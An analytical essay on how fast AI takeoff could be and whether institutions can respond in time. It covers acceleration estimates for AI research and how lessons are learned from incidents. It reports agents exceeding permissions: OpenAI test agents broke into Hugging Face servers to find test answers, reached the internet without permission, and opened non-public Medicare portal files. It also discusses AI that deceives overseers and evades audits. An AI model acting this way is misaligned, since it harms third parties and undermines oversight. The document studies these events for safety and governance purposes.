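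A jump shortens the time institutions have to prepare by as many months as the skipped doublings would have taken. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures jumps similarly, by the years of past progress that would have produced the same improvement. Skipping four doublings removes 48 months if capability normally doubles every year, but only 16 if it doubles every four months. Jumps are therefore the bigger worry when progress is otherwise slow. With yearly doublings and no delay, institutions could still be ready in time after a jump of three doublings.

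The likelihood of a large jump remains disputed. AI Impacts found no argument for one convincing enough to outweigh the extremely low base rate of such jumps across technologies, though it treats the question as open. If AI Impacts is right, a short doubling time threatens institutions more than a sudden jump does.

Assuming a constant doubling time may be too optimistic, because AI that helps to improve AI would shorten it. Suppose that the first doubling takes 12 months and each later one takes a quarter less time. Six doublings then take about 39 months instead of 72. An institution with a 36-month lag would barely respond in time, and a further delay of six months would make it too late. The takeoff is still continuous, because each new system is only twice as capable as the last.

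The lag can vary just as much. The EU's ban on non-consensual sexual images took a little over a year. An institution moving at that pace would be in time in every row of the table, even with the six-month delay, though a rule against loss of control would probably take longer.

### Disputed signs and rules that stop fitting

The formula assumes that everyone recognises the first clear sign, but people may argue about it for a long time. Yudkowsky gives the example of an early AI that partly understands what its operators object to and avoids doing those things where they can see. Its operators might welcome this as good behaviour, while he would regard it as a warning. If officials argue for a year over whether a sign is real, the lag grows by a year. In the fastest takeoff in the table, even a measure as quick as the EU's ban would then be slightly too late.

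Nobody knows *M* in advance either. Researchers can estimate a doubling time from past systems, but the number of doublings left before a danger depends on what the danger requires, which may become clear only afterwards. How sudden progress looks also depends on the measure. Kulveit mentions AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of Go, whose sudden success looks less like a jump when its ability is plotted against the effort spent on learning instead of time. But institutions have to work in calendar time, so a leap caused by a sudden increase in training spending is still a leap for them.

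Alarm might shorten the lag. Christiano expects that by the time extremely powerful AI arrives, people will already be noticing strange things happening. Yudkowsky points to Covid, when governments were alarmed but, in his view, the US drug regulator still worked at a leisurely pace. Some institutions do hurry in a crisis, so *L* isn't fixed, but officials can be alarmed and still not know what rule to write.

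Speed alone makes rules late, but a jump can also defeat rules that are already in force. The formula ignores this effect. *takes on takeoff*, a post about why sudden gains would matter, includes the possibility that safety techniques that work before a jump stop working after it, because the systems are then different in kind. The same could happen to audits and licensing tests. A test that catches clumsy deception may give a clean result for a system that deceives well, so a regulator who acted in time would still have the wrong tool. The post also mentions a false sense of security and the possibility that no warning comes before the catastrophe.

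### AI as normal technology

The best-known argument that institutions will have enough time is *AI as Normal Technology*, by the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025). They call AI "normal" because they see it, like electricity and the internet, as a tool that may transform society but that people control, not as a separate species or a potential superintelligence. They mean this as a description of AI today, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a recommendation for how people should treat it.

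Their prediction depends on separating stages that the term "AI progress" groups together. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, and people and organisations then adopt the products and change how they work. In slides based on the essay, Narayanan uses coding as an example. Large language models are the method, and an AI code editor is the product. In early adoption, individuals use the editor to create simple apps, and full adaptation might mean extremely personalised software. Each stage has its own pace. Factories took decades to benefit much from electric motors because their owners first had to redesign buildings and routines.

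Narayanan and Kapoor think that the last stage is slowest where mistakes would be most serious. Even if a system scores well on tests, a hospital or bank has to show that it is reliable, train staff, satisfy regulators and decide who is liable for errors before adopting it. They expect AI in such areas to lag technical capability by decades. Test scores are also poor predictors of economic effects, since they measure progress in methods and are weak evidence of whether a product is useful. The institutional slowness that people complain about when it delays a new law therefore also delays the technology that the law is meant to govern.

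In *AGI is not a milestone*, Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that matches people at most kinds of mental work. They argue that no capability threshold has special significance, that AGI would have no immediate effect on the world, and that even a long-term economic transformation is uncertain. When the economist Tyler Cowen and others called OpenAI's model o3 a kind of AGI, they replied that the label wasn't crazy but revealed more about the concept of AGI than about o3. They reject policies that treat AGI like nuclear weapons and would rather make society resilient, so that it can absorb shocks and recover from them.

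Many AI researchers also expect AI to be able to do human jobs long before it replaces the people doing them. Sarma and colleagues cite a large survey in which the median researcher expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2047, but full automation of labour only by 2116. Part of this 69-year gap probably comes from differences in question wording, which can shift such estimates by ten to fifteen years.

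*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the essay, accepts that the effects of AI may be gradual at first but denies that AI must therefore be like past technologies. A larger problem is that slow adoption protects people only from harms that need adoption. A biased hiring tool does little damage until employers buy it, but a superhuman agent inside a laboratory could copy itself to outside computers, break into other systems or help to build its successor before any customer used it. Yudkowsky makes a related point about vaccines, which scientists could design in a day by 2021, with testing and approval taking up most of the remaining time. He thought those delays would continue until an AI could get around the bureaucracy. Approval requirements slow down people who follow them, but an agent acting against its developers would not seek approval.

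Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that capability is not the same as power. An agent can do harm only with the access that people give it or that it manages to take, and they expect companies to restrict this access with monitoring, limited permissions and ordinary computer security. This is a serious answer, but it depends on how well a few companies contain their own systems, not on how quickly hospitals and banks adopt AI. Decades of slow adoption have no bearing on how well those companies will do this.

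If a danger requires wide use, every month of slow adoption adds to the lead time. If it doesn't, slow adoption may shorten it, because the public and most officials learn what AI can do from the products they see. Suppose a dangerous agent is 24 months away and products run 12 months behind the best internal systems. Outsiders who relied on products wouldn't see what today's best systems can do for another 12 months, which would leave them only 12 months before the agent arrived. So someone worried about agents inside laboratories would see the slow spread of AI, which reassures Narayanan and Kapoor, as a cause of late warning.

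### Who needs continuity and who needs time

Advocates of social and institutional safeguards differ in what they rely on, so it is too simple to say that a slow takeoff favours building governance and institutional capacity and a fast one favours technical research now. *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism*, a summary of the Yudkowsky–Christiano dispute, draws this conclusion, which is the usual practical one.

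Some institutions need continuity. Krueger allows that people could adapt their norms if change is smooth enough, but the overnight change in his thought experiment is fast as well as sudden, so his argument probably requires time too. Kroll and colleagues want companies to study near misses honestly, which requires survivable failures before a large one. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, who isn't an advocate of sociotechnical safety in particular, makes the argument from continuity most directly. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract the reasoning of guests on a long-running podcast. They found that LeCun considers catastrophic risks manageable because development is gradual, every breakthrough in history has led to countermeasures, and advances spread too quickly within the industry for anyone to keep a decisive lead. Narayanan and Kapoor's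 optimism depends instead on slow spread through the economy, which is compatible with quick spread among companies but protects against different dangers.

A takeoff that is slow in calendar time matters more to those who want to work through legislatures, courts and professions. Dobbe's safety norms took many decades to mature in other fields, and the liability statutes and citizens' assemblies proposed by Curtis and colleagues take years even when nothing goes wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor also rely on slowness, though of adoption rather than research. For all of them, a smooth takeoff over eighteen months would be almost as bad as a sudden jump.

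OpenAI's published strategy depends on takeoff being both slow and continuous. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that a slower takeoff would give people more time to solve the safety problem by experiment and to adapt. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, in which two outsiders reconstruct the reasoning behind this strategy, distinguishes regulation, which needs time, from using each generation of AI to help make the next one safe, which needs continuity. The second could work even in a fairly fast takeoff, as long as no generation is too far ahead of the last. So a continuous takeoff of a year or two could leave regulators far behind without defeating an AI company's technical safety plan.

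Sarma and colleagues plan for both problems. They argue that annual assessments will be too slow if transformative capabilities arrive in the late 2020s, and they want frequent monitoring that can both extrapolate trends and detect sudden breaks in them. They note that some credible forecasters, including leaders of AI companies, expect AGI within one to four years. They write that events may then overtake much of the institutional preparation they recommend, and they see this as a reason to start sooner.

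## How fast could takeoff be, on the evidence so far?

Institutions have less time to respond if AI that helps improve AI keeps shortening the doubling time *D*. In 2026, economists worked out how strong this effect must be to sustain itself, and an outside group spent eleven weeks at an AI company measuring how strong it already was.

### How AI could speed up its own development

The fastest kind of takeoff would be software-only, with AI improving AI methods while computing hardware grows little. Chip factories and power stations take years to build, but a company can use a better training method in its next model.

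Better methods get more capability out of the same chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham and colleagues, reports that the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, fell by a factor of 700 in seven years. If a model can do part of the research, such as writing the code for experiments, the next improvement comes sooner. The resulting model can then do more of the research, so the improvement after that comes even sooner.

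I. J. Good thought that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. Cunningham and colleagues disagree, because ideas get harder to find as research progresses. A laboratory staffed entirely by AI might make ten discoveries in its first month and then need a year for the next ten.

They state the condition for a self-sustaining acceleration in terms of elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1% change in another. Three of them matter here:

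- *a* is how much faster new improvements come when existing methods are 1% better and AI gives no extra help. It is low if the easy ideas are gone.
- *b* is how much faster they come when AI is 1% more capable.
- *c* is how much more capable AI becomes when methods are 1% better.

Progress accelerates by itself, with no growth in staff or chips, if

*a* + *b* × *c* > 1.

The threshold is one because, when methods are 1% better, improvements have to come 1% faster to keep the yearly percentage gain steady. If the sum is below one, growth slows unless the company keeps adding people and chips. In industries from farming to semiconductors, *a* alone has been well below one, so a software-only takeoff depends on the second term, the feedback loop through AI.

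### Fifteen per cent against nine

To estimate the condition from published data, Cunningham and colleagues rewrite it as three numbers whose product must exceed one. The first is the return to research, or how fast methods improve relative to how fast research effort grows. They set it at 1 because the efficiency of methods has roughly tripled each year, as have staff and computing for experiments. Another is how strongly capability responds to better methods. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score, and find that the score rises about 6.5 points when computing grows 2.7-fold. They assume that better methods help as much as more computing does.

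That leaves the gain in research productivity from one more point on the index, which has to be at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than its predecessor, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to it from its predecessor made the company's research 15% more productive.

The paper estimates that the actual productivity gain is about 9% per point, compounded. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model of early 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit from AI on engineering work. Anthropic's engineers later reported that Claude made them four times as productive, and the estimate spreads that gain over the 16 points. The paper calls the fourfold figure very likely too high, and a twofold gain would give only about 4% per point.

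This is only slightly reassuring. The 9% is an average over more than a year, and recent points have probably been worth more than early ones. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, each would have been worth 17%, which is above the threshold. The threshold could be wrong too. The paper cites one estimate that methods become ten times as efficient each year, rather than three times, which would lower the threshold to about 7% if nothing else changed. But research inputs may also have grown faster than assumed, which would raise it. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing going to internal coding agents rose 100-fold in six months. The calculation is useful mainly for showing which numbers to collect, and companies hold most of them.

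*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, considers the point at which AI has taken over all AI research. Better software then lets the same chips run more AI researchers, so research effort grows in step with software. An explosion depends on whether doubling that effort more than doubles the software's efficiency, which Eth and Davidson thought plausible. Cunningham and colleagues set this return at exactly 1, meaning that doubling effort exactly doubles efficiency, so the two papers differ less about the numbers than their conclusions suggest. Cunningham and colleagues describe research that AI partly assists today, whereas Eth and Davidson describe research without people.

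Davidson and Thomas Houlden then estimated the size of such an explosion in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They gave about a 60% chance that it would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. Both figures assume that AI has already automated AI research.

### What could stop it

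Computing power is the most obvious limit on takeoff speed. New methods have to be tested in experiments, which need chips however clever the researcher is. In 2024 about 90% of OpenAI's research computing went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. If progress requires thinking and experiments in fixed proportions, more of one adds little without more of the other. One study of how well they substitute for each other was inconclusive.

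Better training methods may also need bigger computers to work well. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that training methods have improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. A company whose supply of chips stopped growing might find excellent methods that it could not yet use. But the gap could exist only because developers expected more chips every year and had little reason to look for methods that work with few.

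Tasks that resist automation would also slow takeoff. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing, and AI cuts the computing needed for one of them by a factor of a hundred. The total falls by only about half, and further improvements to that process save almost nothing. The paper calls this pattern a growth spurt, in which progress speeds up while AI works through the tasks it is good at, then slows until AI can do the others. AI could also get much better at the narrow skills that help to build AI, which are often easy to check automatically, without improving much at business, politics or medicine. Faster progress inside laboratories might then have little effect on the economy for some time.

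Each of these would slow a takeoff, but none would necessarily stop it for good. If better AI earns more revenue, companies can buy more chips and data, creating another, slower feedback loop.

### Inside Anthropic

The best evidence on whether AI has already sped up its own development comes from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems. METR worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published the results on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, staff surveys, and figures on training compute, headcount and spending on AI agents, and held about fifteen interviews.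 It took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

The central measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Since October 2025, scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did before, which amounts to roughly two years of earlier progress in one year. Press accounts give different ranges for this figure because METR published three:

- 1.5 to 2.8 is the 95% confidence interval around 1.9, the uncertainty from fitting a trend to a limited set of scores.
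- 1.1 to 2.9 is how far the estimate moves when the analysts make other reasonable choices about the data, according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.
- 1.3 to 3 is a judgement. Most of the METR staff on the project think Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, and they would not be surprised by a true figure near either end.

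The widest statistical range therefore includes almost no acceleration.

When METR included models from every developer, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports METR's two possible explanations for the gap. The first is that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated how good its models were, which would make its recent growth look too fast. The second is that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Only the first would mean that the 1.9 is partly an artefact.

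METR is confident that Anthropic did not get this result by increasing its training compute faster than before. It attributes most of the current acceleration to AI, with a guess of 80%, and says that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. AI is mostly assisting Anthropic's researchers rather than doing research by itself, although METR saw some signs that autonomous work would soon matter more.

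The document that Anthropic published with its Haiku 5.5 model had put the speed-up at 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that customers do not have, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Outsiders who looked only at public models would have seen less of the acceleration, which is the delay *V* in practice.

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR says the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduced a post in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the decision. He said explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He agreed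 with many of METR's conclusions and promised Anthropic's own analysis "in the coming weeks". METR also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report and thought it understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* (2026).

METR's result could be too high because the index favours tasks that are easy to check, or because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. It could be too low because some growth rates have risen further in recent months and because the index has sometimes understated practical gains. METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck in methods, computing or data over the next twelve months, but it is not confident in that conclusion, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as more information came in.

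Even a reliable figure of 1.9 would not show that the condition above holds, because the condition is about constant staff and chips, and Anthropic's were growing. A company that doubles its speed and stays there halves its doubling time once. That is bad for institutions with a three-year lag, but it is much slower than a runaway takeoff.

### From a faster researcher to faster research

In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the newest internal model made them about twelve times as productive. METR gave these estimates little weight because respondents put little effort into their answers, and because one person working faster does not speed up a whole company by the same amount.

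Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, estimates that AI has made Anthropic's researchers roughly 2.5 times as productive, although each contributor merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI helps only with coding, a standard economic model gives a productivity gain of √8, or about 2.8 times. The result hardly changes whether coding and the rest of research are good or poor substitutes for each other. It falls to about two if AI writes nearly twice as many lines to do the same job, which is possible.

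He then uses a rule of thumb from Ryan Greenblatt, another AI researcher, in which the pace of research is labour to the power 0.55 times computing to the power 0.45. On this rule, making researchers 2.8 times as productive makes research only 1.8 times as fast, and doubling the pace requires making them 3.5 times as productive.

The rule also gives a rough check on METR's estimate. If 80% of the extra speed comes from AI, then AI alone has made Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast, which requires researchers to be a little over two and a half times as productive. Kwa reached a similar figure from different data. Twelvefold productivity would have made the company almost four times as fast, which is inconsistent with METR's figures. The agreement is modest evidence, because the exponents are guesses and Kwa's code counts came from several months earlier.

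Kwa is not reassured by the weak link between labour and speed. Computing power has been tripling every year, and by Greenblatt's rule that alone multiplies effective research input by about 1.6 each year, on top of whatever AI adds.

### Tasks that are hard to check

On 20 November METR published a further measurement, this time of public models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added longer and more open-ended tasks to METR's earlier set. METR's well-known chart, based on the earlier set, showed that the length of task AI can complete, measured by how long people need for it, doubled about every four months. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at judgement than at coding.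 METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Developers train models partly by rewarding them for correct answers, which works well where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. The choice of a research direction can't be checked this way, or can be checked only much later. If AI does not improve at these choices, people will have to keep making them, and their speed will limit a software-only takeoff.

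OpenAI's own estimates show the same unevenness in ordinary work. The company's *Research acceleration* estimates that from March to October 2026, the share of research tasks its agents completed rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. It also estimates that agents succeeded at 79% of attempts to monitor a training run but only 25% of attempts to write code for the systems that run OpenAI's models.

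OpenAI also asked researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power. On Greenblatt's rule, losing that much would reduce output by about 15%, so the answer implies that the agents speed up work by a factor of about 1.2, well below Anthropic's 1.9. This is weak evidence, because it relies on a hypothetical question and a rough formula, and the two companies may differ. Still, it is a useful check on polls that ask people how much faster they feel. In an earlier METR trial, programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

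In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam uses data of this kind to argue against a fast takeoff. He writes that benchmarks select for tidy tasks that a program can grade, while real work is messy. The forecasts of imminent superintelligence extrapolate from those benchmarks. He says agents inside OpenAI and Google handle much shorter tasks than these forecasts imply, and that the gap grew from June to October. He highlights the length of task that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time, which rose much more slowly than METR's trend or AI 2027, an influential forecast of a fast takeoff, would predict.

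Naam is right that nobody should read a benchmark trend as a forecast of what AI will do in an office. OpenAI's data partly support him, since its agents still fail at more than half of research tasks lasting a few hours, but their success rate on those tasks doubled in seven months. His evidence also concerns how long AI can work alone, whereas METR found that Anthropic's speed-up came mostly from AI helping people. Companies can therefore go a good deal faster before agents can do long projects unsupervised. A takeoff of months would probably need AI to do most of the research itself, and Naam's data count strongly against expecting that very soon.

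### What the forecasts assume

Forecasts of takeoff length are often less comparable than they sound. Davidson's earlier model, which gave about three years, measures from a point well before AI matches people at everything. His 2025 estimate with Houlden measures only from when AI has automated AI research. The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, estimates that takeoff would last about 18 months if neither companies nor governments decide to slow down.

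Other forecasts give a date rather than a duration. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on METR's assessment, Zvi Mowshowitz suggests that full recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that develops its own successors, may be less than a year away on a naive extrapolation. He also quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates Anthropic's data on how much of its research Claude leads and gets nearly full automation by the end of 2027. Both estimates depend on recent trends continuing even on the tasks AI does worst. Jack Clark, another Anthropic co-founder, gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor unaided.

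Forecasters without a stake in a company were more cautious, though they answered before most of the 2026 evidence existed. In August 2025 METR asked experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predictions) how likely it was that the growth of effective computing, which combines chips and better methods, would triple in speed by 2029. The median answer was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters. By October 2026, progress on a roughly comparable measure at Anthropic had nearly doubled in speed.

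A simple calculation shows how much the length of a takeoff depends on the future pace of AI progress. The length also depends on how much progress separates human-level from far superhuman AI, an amount nobody knows, so the table assumes either three or ten years' worth at the pace before October 2025.

| Pace of progress, compared with before October 2025 | Years needed for three years' worth | Years needed for ten years' worth |
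|---|---|---|
| The same | 3.0 | 10.0 |
| 1.4 times, as across all developers | 2.1 | 7.1 |
| 1.9 times, as at Anthropic | 1.6 | 5.3 |
| 1.9 times at first, then doubling every year | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| 1.9 times at first, then doubling every six months | 0.8 | 1.5 |

The evidence is consistent with any takeoff length in the table, from roughly ten months to ten years. Takeoff could also take only a few months if progress started at a higher pace after AI had taken over all research, or more than ten years if computing ran short and progress fell below its old pace. None of these measurements supports a takeoff of minutes or days, which Bostrom called fast. A takeoff of months is possible if the return to research is above one and AI learns to make the judgements it now makes badly. If Anthropic's current speed-up lasts but does not grow, the table gives a takeoff of several years, unless the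 distance to superhuman AI is short.

Nobody has established a probability for any part of this range. Clark gives a 60% chance of an AI that can build its successor, and Davidson and Houlden give a 60% chance of three years of progress in one year. Multiplying the two gives 36%, but this number means very little because Clark's event is not the one that Davidson and Houlden assume. An AI that can build its successor may still be too expensive or too unreliable to replace a research staff. Davidson and Houlden's estimate also depends on a return to research that existing data place near one, where a small error changes the answer from a takeoff that dies out to one that sustains itself. A few companies hold the measurements that could narrow the estimate, such as how much research effort each new model adds, and in Anthropic's case the most informative ones are in the part of METR's report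 that the public cannot read.

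## When can institutions learn from AI incidents?

A takeoff might last ten months or ten years, and institutions could get better at managing AI while it was under way. Much of what they know about safety comes from accidents, because engineers and regulators rarely foresee every way in which a technology can fail. They learn through a loop:

1. An incident happens.
2. Someone notices it.
3. They report it to people who can act on it.
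4. Investigators explain what went wrong.
5. They draw a lesson from the explanation.
6. Everyone who runs similar systems applies the lesson before the next incident.

The loop works only under four conditions. Incidents must be survivable, so that someone is left to investigate and still has the power to change things. They must be visible to someone with a reason to speak up. They must be frequent enough, counting near misses, for people to learn in time. Finally, lessons from one generation of systems must apply to the next, or step 6 will only protect people from systems that are no longer in use.

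### Aviation and nuclear power

US airlines had no reliable way to share lessons with one another until the 1970s. On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA pilots.

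The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a safety reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were wary of confessing mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in April 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, began to run the programme. NASA removes names from the reports. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days, though not for accidents or crimes. Pilots and other aviation staff now send in roughly 100,000 reports a year, and NASA warns the industry about urgent hazards.

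Aviation suits this kind of learning because most mistakes end in a safe landing, the crew usually knows that something went wrong, and airlines fly the same types of aircraft for decades. The NASA programme started sixteen months after the crash, but now that it exists, a warning can go out in days or weeks.

Even aviation can learn from accidents too slowly when the aircraft changes. Nine days after the first Boeing 737 MAX crash, in October 2018, the FAA ordered airlines to give pilots a procedure for the fault. It let the aircraft keep flying, and a second one crashed 132 days after the first.

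The nuclear industry has far fewer accidents to learn from. In March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the reactor core melted. The containment building kept in most of the radioactive material. As at Dulles, a similar incident had come first. Eighteen months earlier, the same type of valve had stuck open at an Ohio plant and operators had made the same mistake, but that reactor was running at low power and suffered no damage. An engineer at the manufacturer urged the company to warn other plants, but no effective warning reached Three Mile Island.

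A presidential commission reported seven months after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Within nine months of the accident, the nuclear industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and circulates lessons from minor events. This gave the industry enough incidents to study, since small faults are common, although meltdowns are rare. The federal regulator set out its main list of new requirements in 1980, covering matters such as operator training and emergency planning, and companies were still modifying plants years afterwards. They had time because the reactors would run for decades, whereas an AI company may replace its best model within months.

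### The Hugging Face break-in

The best test of the loop for AI came in July 2026. Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Between 11 and 13 July, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face's servers to look for answers to the test. Hugging Face itself noticed the attack. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, said that the company had reported the intrusion to law enforcement but did not know which AI model was behind it.

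OpenAI took longer to find out. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a security alert on 19 July started an investigation, which linked the agents to Hugging Face on 20 July, nine days after the break-in began. OpenAI disclosed its involvement the next day, in an announcement acknowledging that Hugging Face had already stopped the activity on its servers by the time the two companies spoke (OpenAI, 2026). *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs the moment of discovery from a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them.

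OpenAI had seen earlier signs in late May, when one of its teams observed an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious activity, and on-call staff let the test continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 5 July OpenAI opened a security incident after an outage, repaired the affected service and restarted the tests. By 8 July the agents were communicating and online again. OpenAI had learned from the outage within days, but the lesson was too narrow. The managers who handled it did not know what the other team had seen in May, so they treated a problem with the agents' behaviour as a fault in one piece of software.

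OpenAI published its full explanation in a technical report on 26 August, 46 days after the break-in began. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published a 91-page analysis the same day. OpenAI had requested the outside analysis and, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), limited it to events between 7 and 13 July. That period includes the attack but not the missed warning signs in May and June, so the public depends mostly on OpenAI's own account of them.

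Official inquiries started at about the same time. Axios reports that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI that week and that other state attorneys general asked the company to preserve documents.

Some steps went faster than they would have in the past. Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events and estimated that this took hours instead of days. The commercial models it tried first refused to process the attack data, so it switched to a model it could run on its own computers. AI can therefore shorten the fourth step of the loop as well as cause incidents, though investigators need a suitable model ready.

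OpenAI also changed its practices quickly. Staff who receive the most severe kind of alert must now pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of written reasoning in all training and testing where models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. This monitoring had not covered the July tests. OpenAI later ran its current monitors on the records and concluded that these monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

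The new pausing rule may stay useful for longer than the software fixes, because it does not depend on how a particular model misbehaves. But even 30 minutes could become too long if agents work faster, and OpenAI says it is aiming for automatic shutdown in severe cases.

### The Medicare portal

The other case took much longer to come to light. On 18 June (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending opened non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, and the Australian government rated the incident as minor. The incident matters here because neither OpenAI nor Services Australia, which runs the portal, noticed it when it happened.

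Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* traces what happened next through emails and text messages that the government released in November. OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of test and training runs. The Hugging Face break-in probably prompted that review, so a conspicuous incident may have exposed one that had gone unnoticed. OpenAI emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 84 days after the breach, using an inbox meant for security tips from the public. Staff first saw the message about 36 hours later. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September and took the portal offline. The Prime Minister's office heard about it on 19 September.

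OpenAI took 55 days to discover the Medicare breach and another 29 to report it. It published its account of what it had learned from Hugging Face and how it would improve its incident response two weeks after discovering the breach and fifteen days before reporting it.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the delay "way too long", according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. But the head of cybersecurity at Services Australia said in a text message, quoted by Information Age, that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. Withholding details is understandable while a vulnerability is still open, but it also keeps other agencies from checking their own systems.

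The table shows how many days after the start of each incident the main steps took place.

| Step | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Incident begins | 11 July | 18 June |
| Victim knows | By day 5 | Day 85 |
| OpenAI knows its agents did it | Day 9 | By day 55 |
| Public knows of OpenAI's part | Day 10 | Day 97 |
| Main response | Day 46, technical report | Day 145, government accepts review |

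The attack on Hugging Face was visible because it was large and the victim was an AI company with good monitoring. A portal run by Services Australia, a government agency, did not have that advantage. If most victims resemble Services Australia, the known incidents are a small and unrepresentative sample.

A shortage of incidents seems to be less of an obstacle to learning. In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also broken into real systems during testing, and OpenAI disclosed six more incidents in September. All the incidents were survivable, and several companies now have reason to look for the same faults.

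### Who has to report, and how quickly

Australian law did not require OpenAI to report the Medicare breach. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament in October that they could choose whether to notify anyone and that they would welcome a legal duty to do so, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. On 10 November Albanese accepted the findings of a rapid review, including mandatory reporting and a new AI regulator. The government plans to introduce a bill in 2027.

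California already had a reporting law, SB 53 (text at Counsel Stack, a legal database). A developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The 15 days run from discovery, although a summary by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee has them running from the incident itself. For an incident like the Medicare breach, counting from discovery would have put the deadline 55 days later.

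The statute's definition of an incident is narrow too. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, and deception by a model counts only if it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, which the law defines as an event that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. State officials said that the Hugging Face attack did not meet the reporting threshold (Pho 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). These limits hinder learning, whereas aviation's programme is useful because people report events that did no harm.

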